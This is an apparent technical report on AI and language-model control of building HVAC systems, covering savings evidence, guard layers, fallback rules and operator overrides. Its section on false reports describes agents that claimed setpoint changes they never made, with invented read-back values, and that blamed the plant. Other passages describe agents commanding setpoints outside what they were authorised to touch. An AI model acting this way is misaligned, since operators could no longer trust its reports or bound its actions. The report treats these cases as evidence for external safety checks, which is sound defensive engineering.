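| Honeywell and PassiveLogic | None | Launch reports |

"Up to 25%" is the best case, and savings in the two case studies were well below it. The average customer may save even less, because vendors tend to publish their successes. Trane's August figure also suggests lower savings. The new controller, an MPC with a neural network as its building model, beat BrainBox's existing algorithms by more than 3%. If that means percentage points, the algorithms now on sale saved about 16% at most in the same tests.

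*As AI Stresses the Grid, R-Zero Looks to Reduce HVAC Use* (Russo, 2026) reports that R-Zero cut HVAC energy by 30%, or 23,000 kWh, across a children's hospital of 521,000 square feet (about 48,000 m²). The baseline was therefore about 77,000 kWh, or 1.6 kWh per square metre, which a hospital that size would ordinarily use on heating and cooling in a few days. The study probably covered a short period or a small part of the building, so the 30% may not hold for the whole hospital over a year. R-Zero also reports that 100% of occupants were satisfied with the temperature, but does not say how many it asked.

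Noda's income figure is even harder to attribute to building control. Net operating income is rent and other revenue minus running costs, so a new tenant can raise it more than a better chiller schedule can.

No independent group seems to have published a measurement of any of these products' savings, but such tests are possible. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages US federal buildings, has worked with a national laboratory to test supervisory software that uses machine learning, as GSA's *GEB with Supervisory Control* describes. In another evaluation, researchers at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory studied Nantum OS in four federal buildings. They estimated that it could save the agency millions of dollars across about 500 large buildings if it performed as well there, according to Bisnow's *Federal Researchers Find Machine Learning In Building Energy Systems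 Is The Future*. A buyer could ask the companies above for a similar test.

### Google's data centres, 2018

The best-documented learned controllers in service before language models came from Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. In 2016 they built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff, who decided whether to apply them. It cut cooling energy use by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Staff found that applying the recommendations took too much effort, so Google let the software issue the commands itself.

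*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cooling controller that ran in the cloud. Every five minutes, it collected readings from thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. It discarded combinations whose effects it could not predict confidently, checked the rest against the operators' limits and sent the best one to the data centre. The local control system there checked that combination against its own limits before applying it.

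Over nine months, the improvement in electricity used per unit of cooling, compared with performance before AI control, grew from 12% to about 30%. These are Google's own figures, and Gamble and Gao don't explain how they adjusted for weather or changes in equipment. They deliberately limited the controller to a narrower operating range than it could have used, which reduced the savings. That may partly explain why 30% is less than the 40% from the recommendations, although the two figures may also have different baselines.

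*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because Google's public description would also fit predictive control. The distinction matters less in practice than it sounds, since a program that learns to predict the result of each setting and then picks the best one has features of both.

### Two chiller plants with Trane, 2021

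Google and DeepMind next tried a similar method in ordinary commercial buildings, where demand for cooling changes with the number of people inside. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live experiments with Trane at two sites. One was a chiller plant that served several university buildings. The other cooled a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

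Their controller, BCOOLER, set 12 things every five minutes, including water temperatures, pump flows and the number of pumps and cooling towers running. It left the fast control of each machine to the existing equipment. At each step it generated up to 100,000 possible commands that met 59 fixed limits on the commands themselves. Ten neural networks then predicted each command's energy use and its effect on 24 measured quantities, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant. BCOOLER normally chose the command with the lowest

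predicted energy + spread of the energy predictions

among those for which

predicted measurement + spread of those predictions ≤ limit

The spread is the standard deviation across the ten networks. If the water must stay at or below 7.2 °C, a command with a prediction of 7.0 °C and a spread of 0.3 °C fails the test, because the sum is 7.3 °C. The networks disagree more about commands unlike those in their training data, so this rule keeps the controller's choices close to that data. In 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, BCOOLER instead favoured promising commands with a wide spread, to learn from the results.

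To measure savings, the researchers alternated daily between BCOOLER and the plant's fixed rules for three months at each site. They ignored the two hours after each changeover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. They tuned the fixed rules before the trial, so the baseline was stronger than the constant 23 °C in Yokohama. BCOOLER used 13% less energy at the mixed-use complex and 9% less at the university.

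The tests were careful, but Google and Trane both had an interest in the outcome, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that two field experiments are not a lasting rollout. The tests also took place between the cooling season and colder weather. BCOOLER saved least when it was hot and the load was high, because a plant near full capacity leaves the controller few choices. Those hours also often set a demand charge.

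BCOOLER saved energy partly by running the cooling towers harder, so that the chillers received colder water and used less power. It also learned to compensate for a faulty sensor. One chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F (about 1 °C) above the plant's main one, so BCOOLER raised that chiller's setpoint by the same amount. It could do this because the two sensors measured nearly the same water, but if the main sensor had been wrong, the controller would have learned to match that error.

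### The problems the researchers reported

The first models' predictions did not depend on the commands. Fixed rules give the same settings in the same conditions, so the plant's past records contained very little evidence of the effect of different settings. A network could predict energy use well from the weather and load alone, but those predictions were useless for choosing a command.

Luo and colleagues found this by testing the network on simple questions whose answers engineers knew, such as how energy use changes if the chilled water is half a degree warmer. They built dozens of these checks and used the combined score to decide whether to deploy a new model. They then cut the inputs from 176 to 50 and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had ten times as much data from the fixed rules.

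Writing down the limits also took far longer than expected. Facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation but had never had to list every limit as an inequality. Some combinations of limits left no permitted command. Other limits stopped BCOOLER from doing what the fixed rules did routinely, and the researchers worked with Trane to relax them.

The live data had missing values, stuck sensors, sudden jumps and readings in different units from the limits. Automatic checks found many of these problems, but others appeared only when staff watched the controller closely or the building rejected its commands. Cleaning and recalibrating equipment changed the plant's behaviour, and the software that applied BCOOLER's commands changed several times during the trial. With so many problems and changes, the researchers could not measure how much each remedy had helped.

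Hand-written rules, rather than the neural networks, chose how many chillers to run. This was because a chiller should not switch on and off more than once in two hours, and the networks looked only 15 minutes ahead.

### How people took back control

In Google's data centres, an operator could leave AI mode at any time, which passed control to the on-site rules, and human commands always took precedence. If the AI broke a safety limit, the system switched automatically to a neutral state. A gradual transfer of control prevented sudden changes in the equipment. The cloud software and the data centre also communicated constantly.

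Fixed rules ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER's recommendations took effect only after a BMS operator turned on a switch. Control went back to the rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than the permitted amount or failed to produce a command. Google or Trane could also stop BCOOLER whenever either was uncomfortable with its choices, and a Trane operator then had to turn the switch on again to restart it.

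BrainBox's controller gives up control in a similar way but takes it back by itself. In Calado Varela's example, a room falls to 10 °C overnight because the equipment is off, and the software raises an alarm and lets the building's own program heat the room. It resumes control once the temperature is stable. An alarm at 10 °C protects pipes more than people. With the heating off and 0 °C outside, the earlier example room, with its 20-hour time constant, would take about 15 hours to cool from 21 °C to 10 °C, so a failure at six in the evening would set off the alarm at about nine the next morning. Because the controller resumes automatically, an unresolved fault could also make control switch back and forth without anyone investigating.

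For maintenance, BrainBox uses the command priorities in BACnet, a common protocol for building equipment that ranks commands from 1 (highest) to 16. BrainBox's software normally writes at priority 9, so a technician can override it by stopping a fan at priority 8. The fan then stays off until the technician clears that command.

### What carries over to a language model

The 9% and 13% savings are poor predictions of what a language model would achieve. BCOOLER learned one plant's behaviour from new measurements every day and compared thousands of commands before choosing one. A language model with frozen weights does not learn from each day's measurements, and it usually proposes a single command without comparing alternatives. BCOOLER also estimated its own uncertainty. Asking GPT-4 the same question ten times, as in Yokohama, shows whether its answers are consistent, but they may be consistent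 even when the model has no basis for them.

BCOOLER also had a different task, running chiller plants rather than controlling the temperatures of individual rooms. It minimised energy use without regard to price, and its 15-minute horizon was much too short for pre-cooling. Matching its performance would therefore not show whether a language model could respond to a time-of-use tariff.

The test method, however, would work for any controller. An owner could tune the existing rules, alternate them with the agent from day to day and compare hours with similar weather and load. Rooms that store a lot of heat would need gaps longer than two hours when switching, or longer blocks of days. The researchers' questions about half a degree of water temperature also suit a language model well. An engineer could ask them before the agent goes live and again after each model update, much as Shioda and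 colleagues tested whether GPT-5 could predict the next five minutes.

Google's practice of starting with a narrow operating range and widening it later is just as easy to copy. BrainBox also introduces control in stages. When it connects a new building, it records normal behaviour for a week or two, then writes a fixed schedule to the equipment before turning on dynamic control.

Turning a facility manager's knowledge into 83 precise limits was a slow part of the BCOOLER project and had little to do with prediction. A language model might be most useful for this work, drafting the limits from conversations and equipment manuals for an engineer to review. Ordinary software could then check, before the controller starts, that the limits always leave at least one permitted command under typical conditions.

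## Limits outside the model and fallback to fixed rules

Limits protect a building only if ordinary software enforces them. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents exceeded the scope their operators had authorised, so a limit that exists only in a prompt is not dependable. The enforcing code has to sit between the model's reply and the building management system (BMS), where nothing the model writes can change it.

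Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested a guard layer of this kind on a working plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant, which several research groups use every day, dries air for a test chamber. Language-model agents had to raise the chamber's temperature or the dew point of the air leaving it by changing one setpoint. For each command, the guard checked that the setpoint was on the run's permitted list, the value was in range, no person had recently changed anything, and the change was not too large or too soon. If the command passed, the guard wrote the value, read it back from the equipment and logged it.

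In 14 runs the agents sent 61 commands, and the guard refused 25. Fifteen of these named a setpoint that was not on the approved list, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The agents were given the goal but not the limits, so fully briefed agents would presumably have had fewer refusals. However, 11 of the 15 off-list commands were for the chilled-water setpoint. The agents were following sound engineering advice in the plant's own notes, which recommend adjusting that setpoint together with the supply-air setpoint, but the operators had not authorised the change.

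With the guard in place, the agents still reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. The other two runs were a poor test because the chamber started out warmer than its equilibrium temperature.

### Checks on the command itself

When a value is out of range, the software can clip it to the nearest permitted value or reject it. Clipping is reasonable for a near miss, such as a heating setpoint of 23.3 °C when the maximum is 23.25 °C, as in the ThermoLLM test. But if the model drops a decimal point and asks for 210 °C instead of 21.0 °C, clipping to that maximum would overheat the room, and the applied setpoint would look normal in the log. In a revised version of that study, Bhatt and colleagues reject the whole reply if any setpoint is missing, out of range or inconsistent, such as a heating setpoint above the cooling setpoint. Fixed rules then take over immediately, which happened at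 0.07% of steps.

Limits on the rate of change catch commands that are in range but too abrupt. The Korean plant limits each step, the change per hour and the total change, and requires a wait between changes. The chamber's time constant is about three hours, so only about 5% of a new setpoint's effect shows after ten minutes. An agent that sees almost no response may raise the setpoint repeatedly, and the limit on total change stops this.

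These limits also restrict good plans. The total limit at the plant was 3 °C, but the earlier pre-cooling example requires lowering a room by 4 °C. An engineer should therefore run the intended strategy through the guard before connecting the agent.

The checks belong as close to the equipment as possible. *APEXA* (2026) describes an agent that automates work at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. The server that drives the motors applies five fixed checks, including limits on the position, speed and duration of a movement. The researchers tested these checks with four different models to confirm that the protection does not depend on which model sends the commands.

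### Equipment, fresh air and water

A model that issues commands every five minutes could start a chiller at 10:00, stop it at 10:05 and start it again at 10:10, which wears out the compressor. The guard should hold each new state for a minimum time. The timer is best placed in the equipment's own controller, because a timer in the agent's software may reset when the software restarts.

The ventilation limit should be a minimum flow of outdoor air, not a minimum damper position, because the flow also depends on fan speed. The minimum depends on the rule the building has to meet. Under ASHRAE's ventilation standard, an office needs 2.5 litres of outdoor air a second per person plus 0.3 per square metre. For ten people in 100 m², that is about 200 m³ an hour, compared with the 310 needed to meet the 1,000 ppm limit in the earlier example. If the carbon dioxide sensor fails, the software should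 supply the flow required for a full room.

Some limits must change with the outdoor temperature. When outdoor air at −10 °C makes up 30% of the supply and the rest is return air at 21 °C, the mixture is at 11.7 °C. At 60% outdoor air, the top of the permitted range in the Tokyo office, it is at 2.4 °C, and a pocket of colder air could freeze the water in a heating coil and burst it. Air handlers in cold climates usually have a low-temperature cut-out that stops the fan at around 3 °C, and an agent should have no way to disable it. The guard can avoid triggering the cut-out by calculating the mixed-air temperature and reducing the permitted damper opening on cold days.

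An agent that minimises cost has a reason to store hot water at a dangerously low temperature. In a room at 20 °C, lowering a storage tank from 60 to 45 °C cuts its standing heat loss by more than a third, and a heat pump also runs more efficiently at the lower temperature. But Legionella, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, multiplies in water between roughly 20 and 45 °C, and health guidance commonly calls for storage at 60 °C. No thermostat or comfort vote would reveal the bacterial growth. The simplest protection is to let the agent choose when the tank heats but not how hot it must get.

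### Doubtful readings and false reports

Simple code can test each sensor reading before the model receives it. An office temperature should lie between about 5 and 45 °C, should not change by several degrees in a minute, and should respond when the heating runs at full power. These tests would catch most of the random readings that disrupted the RL controller described two sections ago. A steady 2 °C error would pass them all, so finding it requires an independent reading, such as one from the return-air sensor or a handheld thermometer. When a reading fails a test, the software should mark it as missing and return that zone to its schedule. The agent can keep running the other zones.

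Operators often already know which sensors to distrust. At the Korean plant, humidity sensors are unreliable below about 5%, where the plant mostly operates, and a dew-point sensor inside the chamber reads high. A humidity reading stuck at 0% once set off a chain of shutdowns. Joo and Kim found that agents used such lessons when they were in the prompt but seldom searched for them. When past incidents were in a searchable journal, the agents called the search tool in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. The checking code and the prompt should therefore both list known bad sensors.

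The agent's account of its actions needs checking too. In at least four of the 14 live runs, agents reported setpoint changes that they had not made. One sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while its replies described five changes, four of them with invented read-back values. When it detected that the setpoint had not moved, its replies attributed this to the plant. An operator's screen should show the value from the equipment, not the agent's description. The guard in *APEXA* goes further and withholds any result that does not come from an executed call.

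### Functions to keep out of reach

The agent should have no write access to fire alarms, smoke control or emergency lighting, so no check on its commands is needed there. In a fire, the alarm system may stop air handlers, close dampers or run fans to keep smoke out of a stairwell, and these functions must work even when the BMS has failed. A list of points the agent may write to is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because any point added later is blocked by default.

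Lighting needs extra care because ordinary and emergency lamps often share a circuit. A self-contained emergency lamp switches to its battery when it loses its supply. If an agent cut power to the whole circuit each evening to save electricity, the emergency lamps would run down their batteries. The agent should control only the switched wire or the dimmer.

### BACnet's sixteen priorities

ASHRAE's Standard 135 defines the BACnet priorities that let a technician overrule BrainBox's software. A commandable point has sixteen numbered slots, and each program writes its value into one of them. The controller uses the value in the lowest-numbered slot that is not empty.

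| Priority | Use in the standard |
|---|---|
| 1 | Manual life safety |
| 2 | Automatic life safety |
| 5 | Critical equipment control |
| 6 | Minimum on and off times |
| 8 | Manual operator |
| 3, 4, 7 and 9 to 16 | No assigned use |

A program releases a command by writing the special value NULL, not an ordinary number, into its own slot. The next occupied slot then takes effect, and if all sixteen are empty, the point uses a stored default.

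An agent should write at a priority between 9 and 15, which ranks below the operator at 8 and above a schedule at 16. If the agent also writes at 8, it and the operator overwrite each other's commands, and when either one releases its command, the other's is lost too. The guard should set the priority number in code rather than take it from the model's reply, because the priority scheme does not stop a program from writing at priority 1.

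Some setpoints are plain values without slots, so each write replaces the previous value and there is no command to release. Before connecting an agent, an engineer should find out which of the points it will control work this way, and either make them commandable or have the software restore the old value.

### A setpoint that outlives its agent

An ordinary BACnet write has no expiry time. Suppose the agent writes to slot 10 and a schedule writes to slot 16. At 15:55 on a summer Friday, the agent is holding an office at 22 °C and intends to raise the setpoint to 26 °C when the price peak begins at 16:00, but its software crashes at 15:56.

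At 18:00 on Friday the schedule writes 30 °C into slot 16, which should turn the cooling off for the weekend, but the 22 °C still in slot 10 overrides it. If the outside temperature averages 27 °C and the room in the earlier example gains 0.5 kW from sunshine and idle equipment, it needs 1.5 kW of cooling until 07:00 on Monday. Over those 61 hours the cooling uses about 23 kWh of electricity and costs $2.91 at SMUD's rates, which cancels almost nine days of savings from pre-cooling. The fixed rules run throughout, but slot 10 also overrides the daytime setpoint they write on Monday.

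A timeout prevents this. It has to be long enough to allow for a slow reply but short enough that conditions in the room don't get much worse. With the Tokyo loop's five-minute interval and slowest reply of 94 seconds, a command might have to last 394 seconds, or 694 seconds (about 12 minutes) to allow for one missed reply. In that time, a room without cooling would warm by about 0.2 °C at the earlier rate of 1.15 °C an hour, and ten people entering a 270 m³ room would raise its carbon dioxide by at most about 130 ppm.

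When the timer runs out, the software writes NULL into slot 10 of every point the agent has commanded. In the Friday example, this happens by about 16:07, and the schedule regains control for the rest of the peak and the weekend. The software should then read the slots back to confirm that they are empty.

A timer is better placed on the building's controller than on the agent's own server, where it is useless if the server crashes or loses its connection. The controller can watch a counter that the agent's software increases only after a command passes its checks. The counter has to keep changing because a fixed "I am running" signal can freeze, just as a sensor can. If it could advance without a valid command, the software could keep signalling after the model had stopped replying.

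ThermoLLM's plans could allow a gentler first stage of fallback. In the revised version, the model plans 75 minutes ahead, but the software applies only the first 15. After one missed reply, the software could apply the second step of the old plan, then release control if the next reply also failed. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Handing control back smoothly

Releasing a setpoint is simple, but releasing a valve can cause a jolt. While the agent commands a valve directly, the PI loop underneath has no influence on the room, but it may keep accumulating error. Take a loop with K = 20% per degree and T = 30 minutes, and a room that has been 0.5 °C too cold for eight hours. The accumulated error is 240 °C·minutes, so on taking over, the loop calculates

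20 × (0.5 + 240 ÷ 30) = 170%

It opens the valve fully, although the room is only half a degree too cold. To avoid the jump, the controller sets the accumulated error so that its first output equals the valve's present position. If the valve is at 50%, that means

accumulated error = 30 × (50 ÷ 20 − 0.5) = 60 °C·minutes

From there, the loop opens the valve gradually. Control engineers call this bumpless transfer, and many commercial controllers include it. Google also made the change gradual in its data centres.

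Setpoints need similar care when many rooms change together. If a hundred rooms return to a 23 °C schedule at once during a price peak, and each room's cooling draws 2.15 kW instead of 0.95 kW, the building's demand rises by 120 kW. SMUD's summer peak charge alone would add about $1,200 to that month's bill. Changing the setpoints gradually over an hour, or returning the rooms to the schedule in groups, avoids most of this increase. Comfort and safety limits should still take effect immediately.

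The agent should not regain control after its first good reply, or an intermittent fault will make the building switch back and forth between the agent and the fixed rules. An owner could require an hour of valid replies before returning comfort setpoints to the agent, and a person's approval after any breach of a safety limit. Joo and Kim ended a run after five refusals in a row, which is a sensible rule for an agent that keeps repeating a request.

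### Choosing the fixed rules

The fallback should need only a clock, the local sensors and rules in the building's own controllers. A fallback that needs a weather forecast may fail in the same network outage as the agent. The fallback also needs a setting for when a sensor fails, such as a fixed valve position with full ventilation.

The building's old schedule, the obvious fallback, may work poorly. The revised ThermoLLM study tested fixed seasonal rules for a week at a time in three US climates. The rules left occupied rooms outside the comfort range in 62% of samples in Chicago in January, but in 8% in Arizona in June, the lowest share of the five controllers and slightly below ThermoLLM's 9.7%. An owner therefore needs to test the rules in every season and tune them, for example by adding a morning warm-up, before the agent goes live. With better rules to fall back on, the owner is also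 less tempted to keep running an agent they doubt.

Fallback rules that nobody has used for a year may no longer fit the building. Alternating between the agent and the rules, as in the chiller-plant trials with Trane, keeps the rules in working order and measures the agent's savings.

### Letting an optimiser make the decision

Some designs reduce the need for checks by giving the final decision to something more predictable. In one, the language model advises an MPC controller. The controller might minimise

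w₁ × energy + w₂ × discomfort

subject to its limits, and somebody has to choose the weights. According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, engineers adjust such weights until the output makes sense, have to do it again when priorities change, and cannot transfer them to a building with a different underlying model. That is repetitive work that depends on what people want, and a language model can translate "the top floor complains every afternoon" into a proposed change in w₂.

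Neubauer and colleagues require that the model in this role not override the solver and that the system have a hard-coded fallback. Liang and co-workers' MPC adviser predicts a chiller plant's behaviour with a neural network trained on the plant's data. The evidence for it is a one-week simulation, so the review still grades it research-only. *LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC* (Pershing, Stone and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for drug factories, where operators often lack the training to use MPC, and demonstrates it on a small temperature-control kit.

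Bad weights usually lead to a wasteful plan that is still within limits, provided that the important limits are constraints and not penalties.

In *InstructMPC* (2025), the language model supplies forecasts instead of weights. It turns a person's instruction, such as a warning that a meeting room will be full from two o'clock, into a prediction for the MPC. The method has a proven performance guarantee for systems with linear dynamics, but a wrong forecast can still lead the MPC to exceed its limits. If the model wrongly predicts an empty room, the MPC can cut the fresh air because it calculates that carbon dioxide will stay below 1,000 ppm, while the real level rises above that. A separate minimum airflow and a carbon dioxide sensor would still protect the people in the room.

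### Masks for a reinforcement-learning controller

A language model can also narrow the choices of a reinforcement-learning (RL) controller. Zhong, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control Framework Integrating Large Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned a model on past operating data from a seven-zone office. Every five minutes, the model lists plausible fan speeds for each zone (an action mask), and from these the RL controller picks the combination with the highest estimated long-term reward.

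The mask makes learning much easier. Four possible speeds in each of seven zones give 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations. If the mask left two speeds per zone, there would be 128. In a simulator calibrated with the office's sensor and occupancy data, the predicted share of dissatisfied people with the mask averaged 7.3%, against a minimum possible 5%. That is 39% lower than for the best ordinary RL controller and 53% lower than for the best language model acting alone, which implies about 12% and 16% respectively. Energy use was 140.9 kWh a day, lower than for any of the ordinary RL controllers. The paper's summary does not include a claim that it was lower than for the language models.

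The mask reflects what operators used to do, so it is not a safety limit. If they habitually under-ventilated a meeting room, the model would learn that this was plausible. The mask might also exclude a rare command that is needed on an unusual day. Fixed code should therefore check the final command, and supply a safe one if the mask allows none.

### Asking again after a rejected command

When the model gives a bad reply, the software can explain the problem and ask for another before falling back to fixed rules. Vyas and Mercangöz, in *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*, tried this on a physical bench heater for 40 minutes per model. The heater had to switch off above 27 °C and on below 25 °C. One agent chose the action, a second checked it, and a third helped revise it after a failure.

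| Model | Correct at first | Correct after reprompting | Decisions | Time outside 25–27 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.0% | 85.3% | 423 | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.5% | 90.0% | 394 | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 99.8% | 554 | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 96.1% | 128 | 56% |

Reprompting helped the weakest model, GPT-3.5, the most, but 15% of its decisions were still wrong afterwards. (The published counts for GPT-4o mini do not match its percentages, so its row is less certain.) GPT-4o made almost no mistakes, yet the temperature was out of range half the time (last column). The heater keeps releasing stored heat after it switches off, and the checker tested only whether a command matched the rule, not whether the rule worked well. GPT-4 also took about 19 seconds per decision, which left old commands in place for longer. An ordinary thermostat applies the same rule without errors or delay.

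The checker in this experiment was also a language model. In a building, a mistaken approval would matter more than a mistaken refusal. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on evaluating self-improving agents, gives a useful rule for combining mechanical and language-model checks: a mechanical rejection always overrides a language model's approval.

Retries also need a limit. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a design for agents in general in which fixed rules pass a command, block it or return it with feedback. When the retries run out, the software blocks the command permanently and sends a person the full history. If replies take as long as 94 seconds, a five-minute loop has time for the original request and at most two retries. The building should run on its schedule until the person responds, since they may not see the alert until morning.

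### A controller that the model writes in advance

The model can also do its work before the building relies on it. In *AutoControl* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025), one language-model agent reads a Brick description of the building and works out which sensors and commands exist. A second writes a PI controller as Python code and suggests starting values for its settings. Software tests the code on a simulated building and, if the result is poor, tunes the settings with particle swarm optimisation, which moves many candidate settings step by step towards the best found so far.

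After that, the controller runs without the language model. It doesn't wait for replies, nobody can inject instructions through a booking note, and an engineer can read the code and test it on every fault before using it. Across three simulated buildings over a week, the average temperature error was 0.32 °C. The root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, was more than twice that, at 0.77 °C, so there were probably some short periods with much larger errors. An engineer would want to look at those first.

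The method needs a correct Brick description and a simulation of the building for tuning, and many older buildings have neither. The controller it produces only holds a setpoint and does not respond to electricity prices or expected visitors. It would therefore suit the control loop below a supervisory controller, or the fallback role. Many owners may get more use from a model that writes better fixed rules than from one that runs the building, though the studies so far do not compare the two.

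### The minimum deployment package

Neubauer and colleagues list six requirements for any language model in HVAC operations, including one that only advises.

| Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Answers that draw on trusted documents, metadata or logs | To tie the output to the actual building and reduce invented facts |
| Human review before anyone acts on output that affects safety | To keep the decision with a qualified person |
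| Hard-coded safety limits outside the model | To enforce physical limits however the model fails |
| A fallback controller or operator override that works without the model | To keep the building running through outages and errors |
| Logs of prompts, sources, outputs and overrides | To allow audits and the analysis of failures |
| Tests on real building data before use | To check performance with the building's own noise, names and layout |

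In their review, Neubauer and colleagues found no prototype with hard limits around the model, a hard-coded fallback and independent sensor watchdogs. The Korean plant now has hard limits, and the revised ThermoLLM has a fallback, though only in simulation. Independent sensor watchdogs still seem to be missing.

The list is a sound starting point but has gaps. It requires a fallback controller "or" an operator override, but a building that is empty at night needs both. It doesn't specify times, such as how long a command may last. The building with the stuck 22 °C setpoint would also technically meet the fallback requirement, since its schedule worked correctly all weekend. An owner can find this fault by stopping the agent's software without warning on an ordinary afternoon and checking whether every point it commands returns to the schedule.

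## Operators' power to override: evidence on people, official guidance and law

Stopping the agent's software on an ordinary afternoon tests only the fallback. For an override to work, somebody also has to notice the problem, know which control to use and be there to use it, and their command has to take precedence over the agent's. Any of these can fail even if the building's manual describes a sound override.

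### Who decides what

The four levels of responsibility that Neubauer and colleagues use differ in how much a person can do before a command takes effect.

| Level | Example in a building | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| The model advises and a human decides | The model suggests starting the second chiller an hour later | An engineer changes the schedule, or doesn't |
| The model produces something and a human reviews it | The model drafts new settings for a PI loop | An engineer checks them before loading them |
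| The model acts alone, at low risk | The model lowers a meeting room's setpoint from 23 to 22 °C | Anyone who dislikes the result can reverse it |
| The model acts alone, at high risk | The model shuts down a boiler in an emergency | There may be no time to step in |

The review recommends that designers choose the level explicitly, because otherwise the software's default settings will determine it. Only four of the 66 studies let a model act alone, all at the low-risk level. One of them, DARLIN, chose setpoints in a simulated office. All four acknowledge that the model's predictions are fragile, but none includes a formal safety analysis.

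One agent can control equipment at several risk levels. Of the controls GPT-5 commanded in the Tokyo emulator, the zone dampers mostly affect comfort, but the outdoor-air damper falls somewhere between low and high risk. Occupants can feel a wrong temperature and complain, but they can't feel a damper closing. It is therefore safer to assign a risk level to each point the agent can write to, and to treat fresh air as high risk unless separate software guarantees a minimum flow.

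### Manual settings that nobody removes

Most overrides begin with a complaint. In the *Buildings* article *Are Your HVAC Controls Helping or Hurting?*, Kevin Callahan of Alerton, a building-controls business owned by Honeywell, describes a typical case. Somebody says a room is too hot, the facility manager changes the permitted temperature range, and nobody remembers to change it back.

The extra energy used when an operator forgets to cancel a manual setting depends on what else the setting blocks. Suppose an operator sets the example room to 24 °C instead of 26 °C on a hot day. The extra cooling uses about 1 kWh of electricity over ten working hours. If the setting also overrides the night schedule, the room stays at 24 °C until morning. With 25 °C outside and 0.5 kW of heat from sunshine and idle equipment, that uses another 2.5 kWh, though some of this electricity would otherwise be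 needed to cool the room at the start of the day.

Utilivisor's *The Impact of Manual Overrides on Efficiency* describes a power cut that reset every control in a group of buildings sharing a chiller plant. With the forgotten overrides gone, the chiller load fell by 6% and consumption fell by 8 to 25%, depending on the building. Utilivisor adjusted the figures for the weather, but a power cut resets other things besides overrides. The company also has an interest in the result, because it sells plant optimisation and had helped to tune this system a few years earlier. The upper end of the range would exceed the savings most vendors of autonomous control claim, so an owner should clear old overrides before measuring what an agent saves.

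Accounts like these explain why manual settings pile up, but not how many there are. An owner can count them by having the BMS list every point that holds a value at the operator's priority (number 8 in BACnet). The start time of each should be in the log.

*User and Occupant Controls in Office Buildings* reports on British field studies of six offices, which social scientists and engineers began in late 1991. Where the controls were poorly defined, systems were more likely to run inefficiently, stay on unnecessarily, or run for a whole area when only a few people were there.

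A simple remedy is an override that ends by itself. Fowler (2014), an engineer writing about building efficiency, suggests an easy-to-reach button that puts equipment under manual control for a limited time, such as 24 hours, and alerts that show when equipment is not in automatic mode. He also warns against preventing operators from overriding. An expiry time suits comfort settings but would be dangerous for maintenance, because a fan stopped for a belt replacement could restart while the technician was still working on it. That job needs a locked isolating switch at the fan, which software cannot reverse.

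The agent also needs a record of each override. Without one, if an operator cools a room after a complaint, the agent may change the neighbouring rooms to compensate for the drop in temperature. ASHE's *Budget-Friendly Decarbonization*, written for hospital engineers, warns that overriding one zone can unbalance the rest of the system and make it work harder. The software should therefore list in each request the points a person has taken over and when each override ends, and the guard layer should refuse any command from the agent for those points.

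ASHE recommends advanced automatic control as a way to reduce the need for overrides. That makes sense where the automation is good, but where it is bad, frequent overrides are the best evidence of the fault, and a target for fewer of them could hide it. A low count may mean that people are comfortable, or that they have given up, as in the areas of the Yokohama office that sent no votes. *A field study on the effect of building automation on perceived comfort* (Tamas, Ouf and O'Brien, 2020) reports interviews with 170 people in 23 buildings on a Canadian campus. Interviews can reach people who never touch a thermostat, whom a count of overrides misses.

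### Attention and skill

The US cyber-security agency CISA and eight partner agencies warn in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that staff who rely heavily on AI may stop watching closely and lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Operational technology means systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance does not measure the effect, but laboratory experiments, many with simulated flight tasks, support the warning. People who monitor a consistently reliable automatic system miss more of its failures than people who monitor one whose reliability varies. An agent that works well for six months creates similar conditions for the staff who monitor it.

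Building staff also rarely spend all their time monitoring. The person responsible for the heating may be at another site, dealing with a leak. The agencies recommend practising with other sources of evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the operator's own senses, so that staff can judge whether the AI's output is valid. Building staff could check three rooms a week with a handheld thermometer and compare the readings with the screen. Regularly running the building on its fixed rules for a day would exercise those rules and keep staff in practice.

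### Colorado, August 2022

On 30 August 2022, with temperatures around 90 °F (32 °C), the utility Xcel Energy locked 22,000 Colorado customers out of their thermostats for hours, Denver7 reported. One customer said that his thermostat displayed an "energy emergency" message and stayed at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C), although he had been able to override similar messages before. Others reported on social media that their homes had reached 88 °F (31 °C).

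All of them had volunteered for a programme that lets Xcel adjust thermostats on the hottest days. According to Boston 25 News, members received a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year, and this was the first time in the programme's six years that Xcel had locked the thermostats. Boston 25 News reports that the programme had 22,000 members in total, while Denver7 and Fox Business' *Colorado utility company locks 22,000 thermostats in 90 degree weather* report 22,000 as the number locked out.

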